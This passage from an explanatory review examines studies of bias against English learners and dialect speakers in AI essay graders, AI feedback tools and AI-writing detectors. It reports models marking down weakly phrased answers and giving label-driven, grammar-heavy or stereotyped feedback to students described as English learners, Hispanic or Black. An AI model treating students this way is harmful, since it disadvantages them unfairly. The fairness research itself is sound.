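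The main weakness of the experiment is that it is hard to rewrite an essay in slang without weakening its argument a little, and the researchers gave each question one human score instead of scoring each version. A careful teacher might also have found some of the altered essays less convincing. There were only 20 essays, all written by the researchers, so the exact penalties don't mean much. But the instruction to ignore style clearly didn't remove the effect.

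For *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues collected 394 maths answers from real students at 75 schools, mostly in the South. Each answer had at least one of four features of AAE, such as double negatives or the verb agreement in *she want harder problems*. The researchers changed these features to their standard forms and left the rest of each answer alone, including the typos.

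GPT-4o gave the original answers an average score of 1.36 out of 4 and the standardized ones 1.39. The 0.03-point difference could easily be due to chance, and it would hardly matter even if it were real. However, many of the standardized answers still had other non-standard features. The study tests the effect of standardizing one verb, which is a smaller change than rewriting an AAE answer in standard English.

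Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. When the researchers told GPT-4o which AAE features to expect and asked it not to penalize them, the average score rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the standardized ones. They suggest that better prompts could reduce bias. But the new prompt also loosened the rubric, requiring only complete and correct work for a 4 instead of a complete explanation or justification. A looser rubric raises everyone's scores, and most of the increase also appeared in the standardized answers, which no longer had the targeted feature. At most, the 0.08-point difference between the two increases might be due to dialect.

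Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, made much heavier changes. A program added spelling errors or Spanish words and phrases to 5,875 essays by students in grades 7 to 10, and GPT-4o graded each essay before and after. The prompt told it to grade the content and ignore language errors. Average scores still fell in most cases, and spelling errors lowered them most. The exception was the weakest quarter of essays, where adding Spanish didn't lower the average. (Mixed-language writing is a subject of its own.)

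The scores also became less consistent, which may matter more. In the weakest quarter, replacing some English words with similar Spanish ones, such as *océano* for *ocean*, took one essay from 45 to 0 out of 100 and another from 10 to 50. These are among the most extreme cases, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and each student gets only one grade. The changes are hard to compare with real writing. Even the mildest spelling condition misspelled a fifth of the words, and the Spanish words were swapped in at random, which few students who grew up with two languages would do.

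A study from Germany, *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026), used 116 short answers by ninth-graders without adding artificial errors. The physics question asked why two astronauts who have lost radio contact can't hear each other shout, but can when they press their helmets together. An expert had rated the physics in each answer from 0 to 2 and, separately, the vocabulary and sentence structure from 0 to 4, ignoring spelling and punctuation.

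The researchers then compared the expert's physics scores with those of 11 automatic graders, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. All 11 were more likely to underrate the physics when the language was weaker, though the effect was statistically significant for only five. Each point lost on the language scale multiplied the odds of an underestimate rather than a correct score by 1.3 to 3.9. This held after accounting for the expert's physics score. The graders did not consistently overrate well-written answers.

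This may be the most direct evidence that weak language can keep a model from recognizing what a student knows. But it comes from answers of about 35 words to a single question. It also concerns weak German in general, so it can't show whether multilingual students are affected more than others.

Feser and Tschisgale cite earlier research in which language also influenced how science teachers judged students' understanding, and they suspect that the task itself is part of the reason. A grader can judge understanding only from what the student writes, and a vague sentence about sound "getting through" could come from a student who understands vibration or from one who doesn't.

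Siedahmed and colleagues summarize earlier work in which human graders penalized AAE grammar more steeply than they penalized a bad essay. GPT-4 was slightly less biased than the human graders. A school that goes back to human graders because its model grader is biased may therefore not get fairer grades.

### English learners in American schools

Studies that use school records to identify English learners find fairly small differences. Kwako and Ormerod fine-tuned XLNet, an older language model, on a collection of more than 25,000 persuasive essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. The model's agreement with the final human score (kappa) was 0.864, higher than the 0.745 between two human raters. The model scored English learners 0.10 standard deviations lower than other students with matching human scores.

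That gap wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. But it went the same way on all 11 essay topics with full data on students' backgrounds, ranging from 0.09 to 0.37 standard deviations, which would be unlikely if there were no real difference. Random error in the human scores could explain some of the gap, because English learners score lower on average.

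The model's internal numbers also contained some information about who was an English learner. Kwako and Ormerod froze the trained model, replaced its final scoring layer, and trained the new layer to predict English-learner status from the same numbers. For essays on distance learning, the predictions agreed with students' actual status with a kappa of 0.75, but they were poor on the other topics. This shows that a scoring model can contain information about a student's background, but not that it uses that information to set the score.

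Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the writers of 5,592 essays from the same collection were native speakers. It was right 82 percent of the time on average, less often than if it had always answered "native", since 90 percent of the writers were native speakers. The exception was again distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. There GPT-4o was right 86 percent of the time, against 75 percent for always answering "native".

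When GPT-4o had correctly identified writers' backgrounds, its scoring errors were larger for non-native writers than for native ones. The study doesn't show that the model marks writers down because it recognizes them as non-native. GPT-4o guessed backgrounds and scored essays in separate sessions, so a guess couldn't affect a score directly. The writers who are easiest to identify probably have the most noticeable learner features, and their essays may be harder to score. The size of an error also doesn't indicate whether the score was too low or too high.

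Newer models may improve on older scoring programs. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with Project Essay Grade (PEG), a program that dates back to the 1960s, on 541 essays from grades 3 and 4. Both PEG and the language models scored English learners differently than human raters did, but the gaps were larger overall for PEG and subtler for the language models. Huang works for Measurement Incorporated, the company behind PEG, which makes a result unfavorable to PEG more credible.

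### Students who are rare in the training data

Fine-tuned graders pose a particular problem for English learners who write excellent answers, because the training data may contain very few similar answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *BRIDGE the Gap*, using eighth-graders' written answers from the California Science Test. Human raters had scored the answers 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14 percent of the answers, and on the median question fewer than 4 percent of those answers got a 2. A set of 1,000 answers would therefore include about five top-scoring answers by English learners.

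Training reduces a model's average error over all the answers, so getting those five wrong costs it almost nothing. The model learns what a top answer looks like mainly from other students, and may treat their style of English as part of what makes the answer good. To measure the effect, the researchers compared the gap in top scores before and after:

bias amplification = (others' top-score rate − English learners' rate, from the model) − (the same difference, from human raters)

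Suppose 5 percent of English learners and 20 percent of other students get a score of 2 from human raters, a gap of 15 percentage points. If 4 percent of English learners and 20 percent of other students get a 2 from the model, the gap is 16 points and the amplification is 1 point.

The real figures were about that size. On five questions, models each trained on about 1,400 answers widened the gap by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4 to 9.0 percent of the existing gap. The effect was statistically significant on all five. The researchers used only 1 percent of the available training answers to imitate a test with little data, so the gap might widen less in a state with far more scored answers. The study also used BERT, a small model from 2018, as the grader.

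This explanation depends on the number of excellent training essays from each group. Gayed counted all of a group's training essays, so the finding that this number didn't predict the group's offset doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation. Most of the 83 essays by Chinese speakers, for example, may have had middling scores.

Two high school students, Fan and Yun (2026), found similar results in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*. Among essays with high human scores, their model underrated non-native writers relative to native ones by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they combined two essay collections, one containing only English learners' work, so some of the gap may come from differences in how the two sets of raters scored.

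To reduce the amplification, Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite top answers from students who weren't English learners in the style of English learners' answers, then filtered out results that didn't look like real students' writing. Adding 20 of these answers to the training data reduced the amplification on four of the five questions, in one case to slightly below zero, and increased it a little on the fifth. Overall accuracy barely changed. Repeating the few real top answers by English learners was much less reliable. The method is an easy fix for a fairly small problem, but it depends on GPT-4o imitating English learners convincingly, and the researchers tested it only on short science answers, where good English isn't part of what the test measures.

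The California answers come from a real state test, but the researchers graded them with their own model, so systems in actual use need separate checks. Texas, for example, began scoring most written answers on its state tests by computer in December 2023, and a small offset in scores matters more when it affects a whole state.

Test makers don't always check fairness first. LanguageCert, which offers English exams, divided the validation of its automated writing scores into phases and left differences between groups of test-takers to the third. It says in its report on the first phase that the report isn't a definitive evaluation. The later phase is needed even when overall agreement is good. Gayed's model met the usual standard for kappa but placed nearly half of the Japanese speakers' high-band essays in a lower band.

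## Does feedback change when a student is labelled an English learner?

An essay can get a fair score and still receive comments only on its spelling. Tan and colleagues' experiment on feedback, *Marked Pedagogies*, had four models respond to 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform rather than the work of aliens.

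The prompt told the model to act as a middle school English teacher and to write comments on particular passages that would "best address the student's needs". One run included nothing else about the student, and another added the sentence "The student has an English language learner designation." Further runs described the writer as Hispanic, Black, White, unmotivated and so on. The researchers attached each label to all 600 essays, regardless of who had written them, so any consistent difference in the comments must come from the label.

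When the student was labelled an English learner, GPT-3.5 wrote in one comment, "The correct spelling is 'technology'." Without a label, GPT-4o wrote, "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim." When the prompt described the student as Hispanic and mentioned no language, Llama 3.3 wrote, "Remember to use standard English spelling and grammar to convey your argument effectively." The researchers picked these examples from three different models, so the evidence that feedback changes with the student's description comes from the word counts.

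### From 4.9 to 8.7 percent

To find the words that a label brings out, Tan and colleagues compared how often each word appeared with and without it. Leaving out one refinement, the measure is

log-odds ratio = ln[(a / (A − a)) / (b / (B − b))]

where a is the number of times the word appears in the labelled feedback, A is the number of words in that feedback, and b and B are the same counts for the unlabelled feedback. Suppose *spelling* appears 300 times in 10,000 words with the label and 150 times in 10,000 without it. The odds are 300/9,700 and 150/9,850, their ratio is about 2.03, and its logarithm is 0.71.

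Rare words can produce large ratios by luck, so the next step divides by the likely size of the error:

z = log-odds ratio / √(1/a + 1/b)

For *spelling*, the error is √(1/300 + 1/150) = 0.1, and z is about 7. A word that appears three times with the label and once without has a higher ratio, but its z is only about 1. The refinement adds to every count in proportion to how common the word is overall, which makes the estimates for rare words more stable. The researchers kept words that occurred at least 30 times and had a z beyond 1.96. They dropped filler words and words about the essay topics, then took the 20 words with the highest z among those that stood out in more than one model.

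When a student was labelled an English learner, words such as *formal*, *spelling*, *vocabulary*, *verb*, *tense*, *plural* and *mistake* became more common in the feedback, while words such as *evidence*, *argument*, *claim*, *reasoning* and *counterargument* became rarer. *Should* also became more common and *consider* rarer, so the comments sounded more like orders.

The second measure, concentration, shows how much of the feedback consists of those 20 words:

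concentration = 100 × (words on the list) / (all words except filler and topic words)

The invented comment *Remember to check your spelling* scores 67 percent because two of its three countable words, *remember* and *spelling*, are on the list. Real feedback averaged 4.9 percent without a label, and the English-learner label added 3.8 percentage points, a 78 percent increase. In feedback with 200 countable words, that means about 17 words from the list instead of 10.

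The 78 percent figure slightly overstates the evidence for the hypothesis. The researchers chose the 20 words because the label had made them more common, then measured the increase in the same feedback, so an increase was almost guaranteed. They could have avoided this by choosing the words with half of the essays and measuring them in the other half. The list also contains general words such as *should*, *instead* and *understand*, which could appear in any comment. Still, the effect is large, the themes were similar in all four models, and most of the words clearly concern language.

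Each label in this table has its own list of 20 words, so the rows show how far each label moved the feedback towards that list. They don't show which group got the most corrections.

| Label | Concentration without a label (%) | Change with the label (points) | Some words that became more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | 4.9 | +3.8 | formal, spelling, verb, tense |
| Learning disability | 3.3 | +3.3 | help, great, easier, shorter |
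| Below academic standards | 10.6 | +2.4 | error, unclear, grammar, proofread |
| Hispanic | 1.7 | +2.0 | family, cultural, English, vocabulary |
| Black | 1.0 | +1.9 | powerful, excellent, experience, our |

The Hispanic list shares seven words with the English-learner list, among them *English*, *vocabulary*, *verb* and *formal*. This is the least defensible result in the study, because many Hispanic students have spoken English all their lives and the label gives no information about anyone's grammar. But *error* and *proofread* were rarer in feedback to "Hispanic" students than to "White" ones. The feedback seems to have focused less on mistakes in general and more on English as a language, with some advice about culture. GPT-4o suggested that one student mention "family responsibilities" as a reason for not having time to volunteer.

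### Does an English learner need these corrections?

The English-learner result is harder to judge, because the prompt contained an instruction to write comments that address the student's needs, followed by one fact about the student. A human teacher given the same two sentences would probably also pay more attention to language.

Corrections also help students write more accurately. *Investigating the types and use of feedback* (Wolf and Oh, 2024) summarizes a 2012 experiment with 268 second-language students aged 14 and 15. Teachers gave one group the correct forms and another group codes for the types of error. Both groups later wrote more accurately than students who got no feedback from their teachers.

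The corrections in *Marked Pedagogies* fit the English learner label poorly, since many eighth-graders forget to capitalize *I*, misspell *technology* or leave apostrophes out of contractions, whatever language they speak at home. The essay was also the same in every run, so if *technology* needed correcting, it needed correcting for the unlabelled student too. That student arguably lost out by not being told about a spelling mistake.

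The concentration measure can't show whether the labelled student lost any feedback on ideas. Suppose a model writes five comments on grammar and five on evidence, and the label makes it add five more on grammar. The share about evidence falls from a half to a third, but the student still gets all five comments on evidence. If the model instead replaces three comments on evidence with three on grammar, the student gets only two on evidence. Tan and colleagues describe the language comments as coming at the expense of comments on ideas, but word shares alone can't distinguish the two cases.

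Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, accepts that a teacher who knows a student well might reasonably concentrate on mechanics. But the teacher decides this case by case, Tan objects, while the models do it to every student labelled an English learner. This is a good argument, since the label covers both newcomers who can barely write a paragraph and students one test away from losing the label. It would be stronger with evidence that the models ignore this difference. Researchers could check whether the label adds as many corrections to a clean essay as to one full of errors, or ask experienced teachers of English learners whether they would rather give students the comments generated with the label or without it.

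### What teachers do

Tan and colleagues connect their results to earlier research finding that teachers, especially White teachers, tend to praise minority students' work too much and to hold back substantive criticism for fear of seeming racist. The models' feedback to "Black" students closely fits this pattern. It contained *excellent* and *powerful* more often than feedback to "White" students did, and *unclear*, *evidence* and *correct* less often.

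The paper's abstract says that feedback to students marked by language often showed the same biases, but the English-learner list supports only half of that. Words about the argument became rarer, which could be a form of withheld criticism. There is no praise on the list, and *strong* and *potential* became rarer. A student with this label gets blunter comments, not kinder ones. (Nobody in this study was both Black and an English learner, since the researchers tested one label at a time.)

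A closer parallel is teachers' habit of commenting more on English learners' grammar than on their content. In Wolf and Oh's own study, four teachers of English as a second language commented on essays by 106 middle school English learners, and a fifth teacher commented on essays by 24 honors students who weren't English learners. Grammar accounted for 39 to 49 percent of the comments to learners, depending on how well they wrote, and content for 13 to 15 percent. For the honors students, 24 percent of the comments were about grammar and 26 percent were about content.

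These shares don't by themselves show that the teachers were biased, because the learners received more comments overall, about 12 each compared with 1.4 for each honors student. Going by the totals, each learner received about 1.5 comments on content, compared with 0.4 for each honors student. The learners' essays also had more errors. Criterion, an ETS feedback program that predates chatbots, flagged 10 to 21 problems in the average learner's essay and 6 in the average honors essay. The teachers may therefore have been responding to differences in the essays, which can't be true of the models because they received the same essay both times.

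Students may not share their teachers' priorities for feedback. Wolf and Oh cite research from Hong Kong secondary schools in which teachers focused on language errors because they thought these were more urgent, while their students wanted more comments on content and organization.

An experienced teacher may also adapt to weaker writers without correcting them more. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments by one college writing instructor. Students with lower grades got less praise than students with higher grades (27 percent of comments against 42) and more comments about what the assignment required (30 percent against 18). Comments on mistakes were about equally common for both groups, at 14 and 13 percent. None of the six older models the study tested made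 either of the instructor's adjustments. The instructor's approach also differs sharply from that of the models in *Marked Pedagogies*, which wrote more about errors, spelling and grammar when told that a student was below standard. However, the comparison rests on only one instructor, and the test left out the course for second-language writers.

### Newer models

All four models in the experiment are now out of date. In June, Sparks (2026) pointed out in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* that the experiment had left out the newest models of the time. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the English-learner test since, but two later studies each cover part of the question.

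Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) tested in *EduFair-Bench* whether labelling a student's first language changes how models tutor. They told five tutor models, including GPT-5-mini, either that a student's first language was English or that it wasn't. Each tutor then worked through maths, physics and chemistry questions with a simulated student, a small Llama model given the same instructions every time. Another model judged whether the tutor spotted mistakes, gave away answers, broke problems into steps, suggested a usable next step and corrected the student in a suitable tone.

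For each measure, the researchers compared the two conversations about every question. Their effect size is 0 if the differences balance out and 1 if they all favour the same group, and they count anything above 0.10 as meaningful. In physics, the first-language label had an average effect of 0.21 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Labels about language and immigration generally had larger effects than labels about gender or income. In all three subjects, a tutor trained specifically for teaching had larger language gaps than the model it was built from.

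These averages ignore direction, so they can't show whether the tutors treated the non-native speaker worse. Even a tutor that ignored the label would have an average above zero, because chance differences in either direction count as gaps. With the 150 physics questions given to GPT-5-mini, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.07, or more if many pairs of conversations tied. The figure of 0.21 is probably a real effect, but many of the smaller ones may not be. The student was also simulated, so the results can't show whether anybody learned less physics.

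The other study, *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026), looked at feedback on essays but used no labels. It compared comments by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 3,021 comments by 61 experienced English teachers. Direct corrections appeared in 56 percent of the models' comments and 25 percent of the teachers'. Asking the newer models for more varied comments made little difference. Mei Tan told The Hechinger Report that the older models' ordinary feedback was also rather discouraging and focused on corrections. Feedback given without a label is therefore a poor standard of good teaching, and English learners will still get many corrections when the model isn't told their label.

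### Do learners write better afterwards?

A change in the wording of feedback matters to a student only if it affects what the student does next. *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 459 upper secondary students who were learning English as a foreign language. The students wrote an argumentative essay and then revised it, either with feedback from GPT-3.5 or without feedback. An automated scorer rated the revisions of students who got feedback 0.19 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. These students also reported more motivation and more positive emotions.

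The students in this trial also wrote a second essay on a new topic, which matters because better revisions don't prove that they learned anything. According to *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), those who had received feedback did 0.13 standard deviations better on the second essay, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .259). This result is too uncertain to rule out either no learning or a gain as large as the one in the revisions.

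Comparing a model's feedback with no feedback is also a weak test. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) used a stronger comparison in a trial with 354 undergraduates. Students revised better when teaching assistants could draw on a model's suggestions than when the assistants wrote their comments alone. The trial wasn't specifically about English learners, and a person checked the suggestions before students saw them.

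Many students don't open AI feedback when it is offered outside a trial. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, offered grammar feedback based on GPT-4o to 1,899 university students in a compulsory English course. Four experienced teachers gave a sample of the comments average ratings of around 4.5 out of 5. Half of the students never opened the feedback, and students viewed only 13 percent of the nearly 145,000 comments. The researchers had no control group and didn't measure learning.

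More encouragingly, ASCD, a US association for educators, describes a 2023 meta-analysis of 20 studies of automated writing feedback, most of which predate chatbots. It found a medium-sized average effect on revisions and new writing, and a larger effect for multilingual learners. In *Promoting revision in L2 writing* (Park and Ryoo, 2026), second-language writers who used AI feedback agents revised about six times and wrote longer texts, but they found the comments on higher-order matters too vague. The English-learner label made words such as *specific*, *evidence* and *detail* rarer in feedback, so it might make this complaint more common.

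No trial of model feedback seems to have included students whom US schools designate as English learners, and none compared feedback written with the label to feedback written without it. The extra grammar comments might help these students or displace more useful advice, or the students might ignore both kinds of feedback.

### How a label could reach the model

As The Hechinger Report points out about the experiment, few teachers would type "this student is an English learner" above every essay. But schools already store language status in their databases, often alongside test scores, attendance and disability records, and a feedback tool connected to such a database could copy the label into the prompt without the teacher seeing it. A model can't reliably identify which facts in its prompt are irrelevant, so the label could affect a comment on the student's evidence as easily as one on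 verb tenses.

How often products pass the label to their models is unclear. Lena Phalen, who worked on *Marked Pedagogies*, told Sparks that "we don't know" what information tools can reach once schools integrate them into their systems. Tan and colleagues write that most platforms don't disclose how they prompt their models. The results therefore show what could happen if a product passed on the label, but not whether MagicSchool or any other product does.

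Removing labels from the prompt wouldn't remove every clue about the student. Tan and colleagues also gave the models names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily instead of labels. With names associated with Black students, the models used more of the words typical of the "Black" label, but names had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels. The reported results don't include an effect of names on the words typical of the English-learner label. Models can also find clues in the essay itself, as GPT-4o did when it guessed whether writers were native speakers, though its guesses were often wrong.

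A teacher can give a model useful information about a student without using any of these categories. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own writing coach, told Sparks that she avoids background details and describes the task instead. She might say that a student usually writes one to three sentences and that the goal is four or five. For an English learner, a teacher could note that the student is practising the past tense. That would prompt the model to comment on the verb in *Last year, I write a letter* without prompting it to say less about the argument.

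## Do AI-writing detectors wrongly flag non-native writers more often?

A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay can paste it into a detector, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be machine-written. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers used detectors regularly. A detector gives a label or a percentage that neither the teacher nor the student can check, whereas plagiarism software shows the source that a copied passage matches.

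In 2023, several popular detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers far more often than native ones. The gap has since shrunk to almost nothing in detector companies' own tests. But independent tests of current detectors are scarce, and one still showed a large gap in English.

### Plain English and predictable English

The simplest detectors use perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so a detector can flag any text whose perplexity falls below a cut-off. Many detectors also use "burstiness", roughly how much the sentences vary in length and structure, because machine-written sentences tend to vary less.

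People can write predictable text too. A student with a small English vocabulary might call a film, a book and a teacher *very good*, where a classmate might use three different words. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured predictability with a small Llama model. The average corresponds to a perplexity of about 12 for a set of TOEFL essays by Chinese students and about 20 for essays by US eighth-graders. A detector that flags text with a perplexity below 15 as AI-written would wrongly flag the typical TOEFL essay.

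Errors raise perplexity, as *she want* did in the four-word example earlier. Al Ali and colleagues also compared 450 essays by learners of Czech with 450 by native schoolchildren, and the learners' perplexity was about a third higher. They attribute this to Czech having many more word endings to get wrong, so that the errors outweigh the small vocabulary. The learners most at risk from a perplexity detector are therefore probably the careful ones who write short, correct sentences with common words, rather than the weakest ones.

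Most detectors sold today are trained classifiers. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers collect human-written and machine-written essays and train a program to tell them apart. Some programs use a list of measurements, which may include perplexity. Others are adapted from a language model such as RoBERTa and learn their own cues from the raw text. An adapted model is often slightly more accurate on essays like its training examples, but it can do much worse on essays about new topics or from new chatbots, and it is hard to find out which cues it uses.

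Al Ali and colleagues' own detector correctly labelled 71.6 percent of the native children's Czech essays as human. But the files contained non-breaking spaces (invisible characters that keep two words on the same line), and when the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the figure fell to 42.4 percent. The training texts had contained no non-breaking spaces, and the researchers suspect that the detector had learned to associate anything rare with human authors.

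A classifier that doesn't use perplexity can still wrongly flag learners more often than other writers if few of the human-written texts in its training data are by learners. Training it on enough plain English written by people can prevent this.

### Ninety-one TOEFL essays

The best-known evidence comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with about 5 percent of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector. All seven detectors flagged the same 18, which had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays.

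To test whether vocabulary was responsible, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT change the word choices in both sets of essays. Giving the TOEFL essays a more native-like vocabulary lowered the average false-positive rate from 61 to 12 percent, while simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised it from 5 to 57 percent. As expected, perplexity rose in the TOEFL essays and fell in the American ones.

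This experiment's result for the TOEFL essays is more convincing than its result for the American essays. ChatGPT had reworded every essay, and *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (Emi, 2025) lists counting these essays as human among the study's flaws. This is a real problem for the American essays, since the detectors may have reacted to traces of ChatGPT's rewording instead of to the simpler words. But it makes the TOEFL result more striking. The detectors flagged those essays much less often after ChatGPT had reworded them, so the richer vocabulary must have outweighed any such traces.

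The study also has other weaknesses, and they aren't equally serious:

- **Sample size.** Ninety-one essays are plenty to show a gap this wide, but they all come from one forum, so they say little about a Spanish speaker in Texas.
- **Length.** Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, points out that all the TOEFL essays were under 150 words. Its own product doesn't score texts that short.
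- **Age.** Most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019.
- **Different sources.** The TOEFL essays were exam practice and the American ones were school essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. Exam practice encourages stock openings and tidy structure, so a native speaker answering the same TOEFL questions might also have been flagged.

The last objection is the most damaging because it affects the comparison itself. Liang and colleagues did find some support in another dataset, 1,574 papers accepted at a machine learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had slightly lower perplexity, even after accounting for reviewers' ratings. But an author's country is a rough guide to their first language, and the result was only just statistically significant.

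*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023), which argues against AI detectors, concluded that there wasn't yet enough evidence to say they are biased against non-native writers. That conclusion was reasonable for detectors in general but hard to defend for these seven detectors.

### The same essays, newer detectors

Those 91 essays have since become a standard test.

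| Detector | Who reported the result | TOEFL essays flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven detectors, 2023 | Liang and colleagues | 61.2 |
| Plagramme | Al Ali and colleagues | 23.1 |
| GPTZero | GPTZero, as quoted by Emi | 1.1 |
| Pangram | Emi, for Pangram | 0 |

GPTZero also labelled another 6.6 percent of the essays "possible AI content", which a suspicious teacher might not distinguish from a flag.

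The only one of the three newer results that doesn't come from the companies is much the worst. Plagramme, a commercial detector, flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays and none of the 88 American ones. Its scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so the old perplexity explanation doesn't fit, and no other has replaced it. Al Ali and colleagues treat this as a side experiment and stress that they found no systematic bias. That is true of their Czech essays, where Plagramme flagged 2 percent of the learners' texts and 1 percent of the native children's. But the TOEFL result is more relevant to a school that teaches in English.

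Plagramme may be a weaker detector than Pangram. The companies' figures may also make their detectors look better than they are, because the essays have been public since 2023 and any developer could have checked a detector against them before announcing a result. Emi writes that Pangram kept its test essays out of its training data.

The larger tests run by companies are more informative. Turnitin sampled up to 2,000 short texts and up to 2,000 long texts from each group, native and second-language writers. For texts of at least 300 words, it found no significant difference in how often the two groups were wrongly flagged. Emi gives the rates as 1.4 percent for second-language writers and 1.3 percent for native writers. With samples of that size, chance can produce a difference of about 0.7 percentage points. The test rules out anything like the 2023 gap, but it could have missed a rate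 50 percent higher for second-language writers.

For texts of 150 to 300 words, Turnitin found a larger gap between native and non-native writers, and error rates significantly above its 1 percent target. It had already raised its minimum length to 300 words. That minimum protects students whose teachers use Turnitin, but not a newcomer whose half-page text is checked with a free detector that has no minimum.

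In the largest test, run by Pangram, the company's own detector wrongly flagged 8 of 25,021 texts by learners of English, or 0.032 percent. None of the 8 came from the 3,907 essays in ELLIPSE, a collection by English learners in US secondary schools. If these figures hold up elsewhere, the gap between native and non-native writers has closed for practical purposes. However, Pangram sells the detector it tested, and a false-positive rate doesn't measure how well a detector catches AI writing, since a program that never flagged anything would score zero.

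Emi attributes the result largely to training. Pangram's human-written training examples include informal writing from social media and English from foreign websites. For each human text, the developers generate a machine-written one on the same topic and at the same level, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat simple English as a sign of machine writing. They then look for human texts that the detector still mislabels and train it further on those.

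A study by ETS supports the idea that a detector can use perplexity without being unfair to non-native writers, provided that its training data includes enough of them. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and the detectors were close to 100 percent accurate. According to Emi, they tested around 2,000 samples by non-native speakers and found no bias, even though perplexity was one of the measurements.

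But machine-written text is unusually easy to detect in an exam. Hao, who also works at ETS, notes that the questions and time limit are fixed and that many genuine answers are available for comparison. ETS can also record keystrokes, and a pasted essay lacks the pauses and revisions of a composed one. A history teacher with thirty essays on thirty topics has none of these advantages. GRE takers also tend to write better English than a ninth-grader in the second year of learning it.

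### One manuscript, two versions

Native and non-native writers may differ in more than their language, which complicates comparisons between them. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two versions of each document. It uses 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and university application essays, along with versions revised by human editors at the company Wordvice. The editors were native speakers, and company rules let them use AI only to catch mechanical errors. Both versions have the same author and content, so a detector that responds only to who wrote the text should score them alike.

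The researchers ran 13 open detectors on every pair. This table shows some results for the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, which are almost certainly all human-written.

| Detector | Originals flagged (%) | Edited versions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 21.9 | 8.9 |
| RADAR | 75.8 | 70.1 |
| Binoculars | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| LastDE+ | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| RoBERTa | 92.7 | 94.4 |
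| Log-likelihood | 99.6 | 99.7 |

Well over half of the false positives from MAGE, a trained classifier, disappeared after a native speaker edited the text, so MAGE had flagged those documents only because of how the English was written. This is very direct evidence of bias against non-native English. MAGE's scores also fell more when documents were edited more heavily. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average drop was 0.03 for the least edited fifth of documents and 0.21 for the most edited fifth.

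By contrast, Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagged more documents after editing. Both use a language model's probabilities, and editors probably make text more predictable by removing errors, as the Czech results would suggest. An applicant who pays for human proofreading could therefore be more likely to be flagged by one detector and less likely to be flagged by another.

The absolute rates deserve much less trust than the changes. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, their conversion puts the cut-off at a perplexity of e⁵, or about 148. Hardly any ordinary prose is that unpredictable, so the detector flagged nearly everybody, and its 99.6 percent is a fact about the cut-off. (The paper also prints a second set of rates for the same years, in which RADAR flags 88.3 percent of the originals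 instead of 75.8.)

The 93 percent figure for RoBERTa, a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for GPT-2's output, is also odd. Chambers and Kelley ran what seems to be the same detector, perhaps in a different size, on about 60,000 Reddit posts, and it flagged only 1.7 percent of them. Research papers are very different from Reddit posts, but genre alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The two teams may have read the detector's two output labels in opposite ways, which would be worth checking.

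The study included no native writers and tested no commercial detectors, so it can't show whether Turnitin or Pangram wrongly flags non-native writers more often. One of its three researchers works for Wordvice. The study found that some detectors respond to a text's polish as well as its origin, and that polish makes some of them more likely to label a text as AI-written and others less likely.

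### English learners and speakers of other varieties

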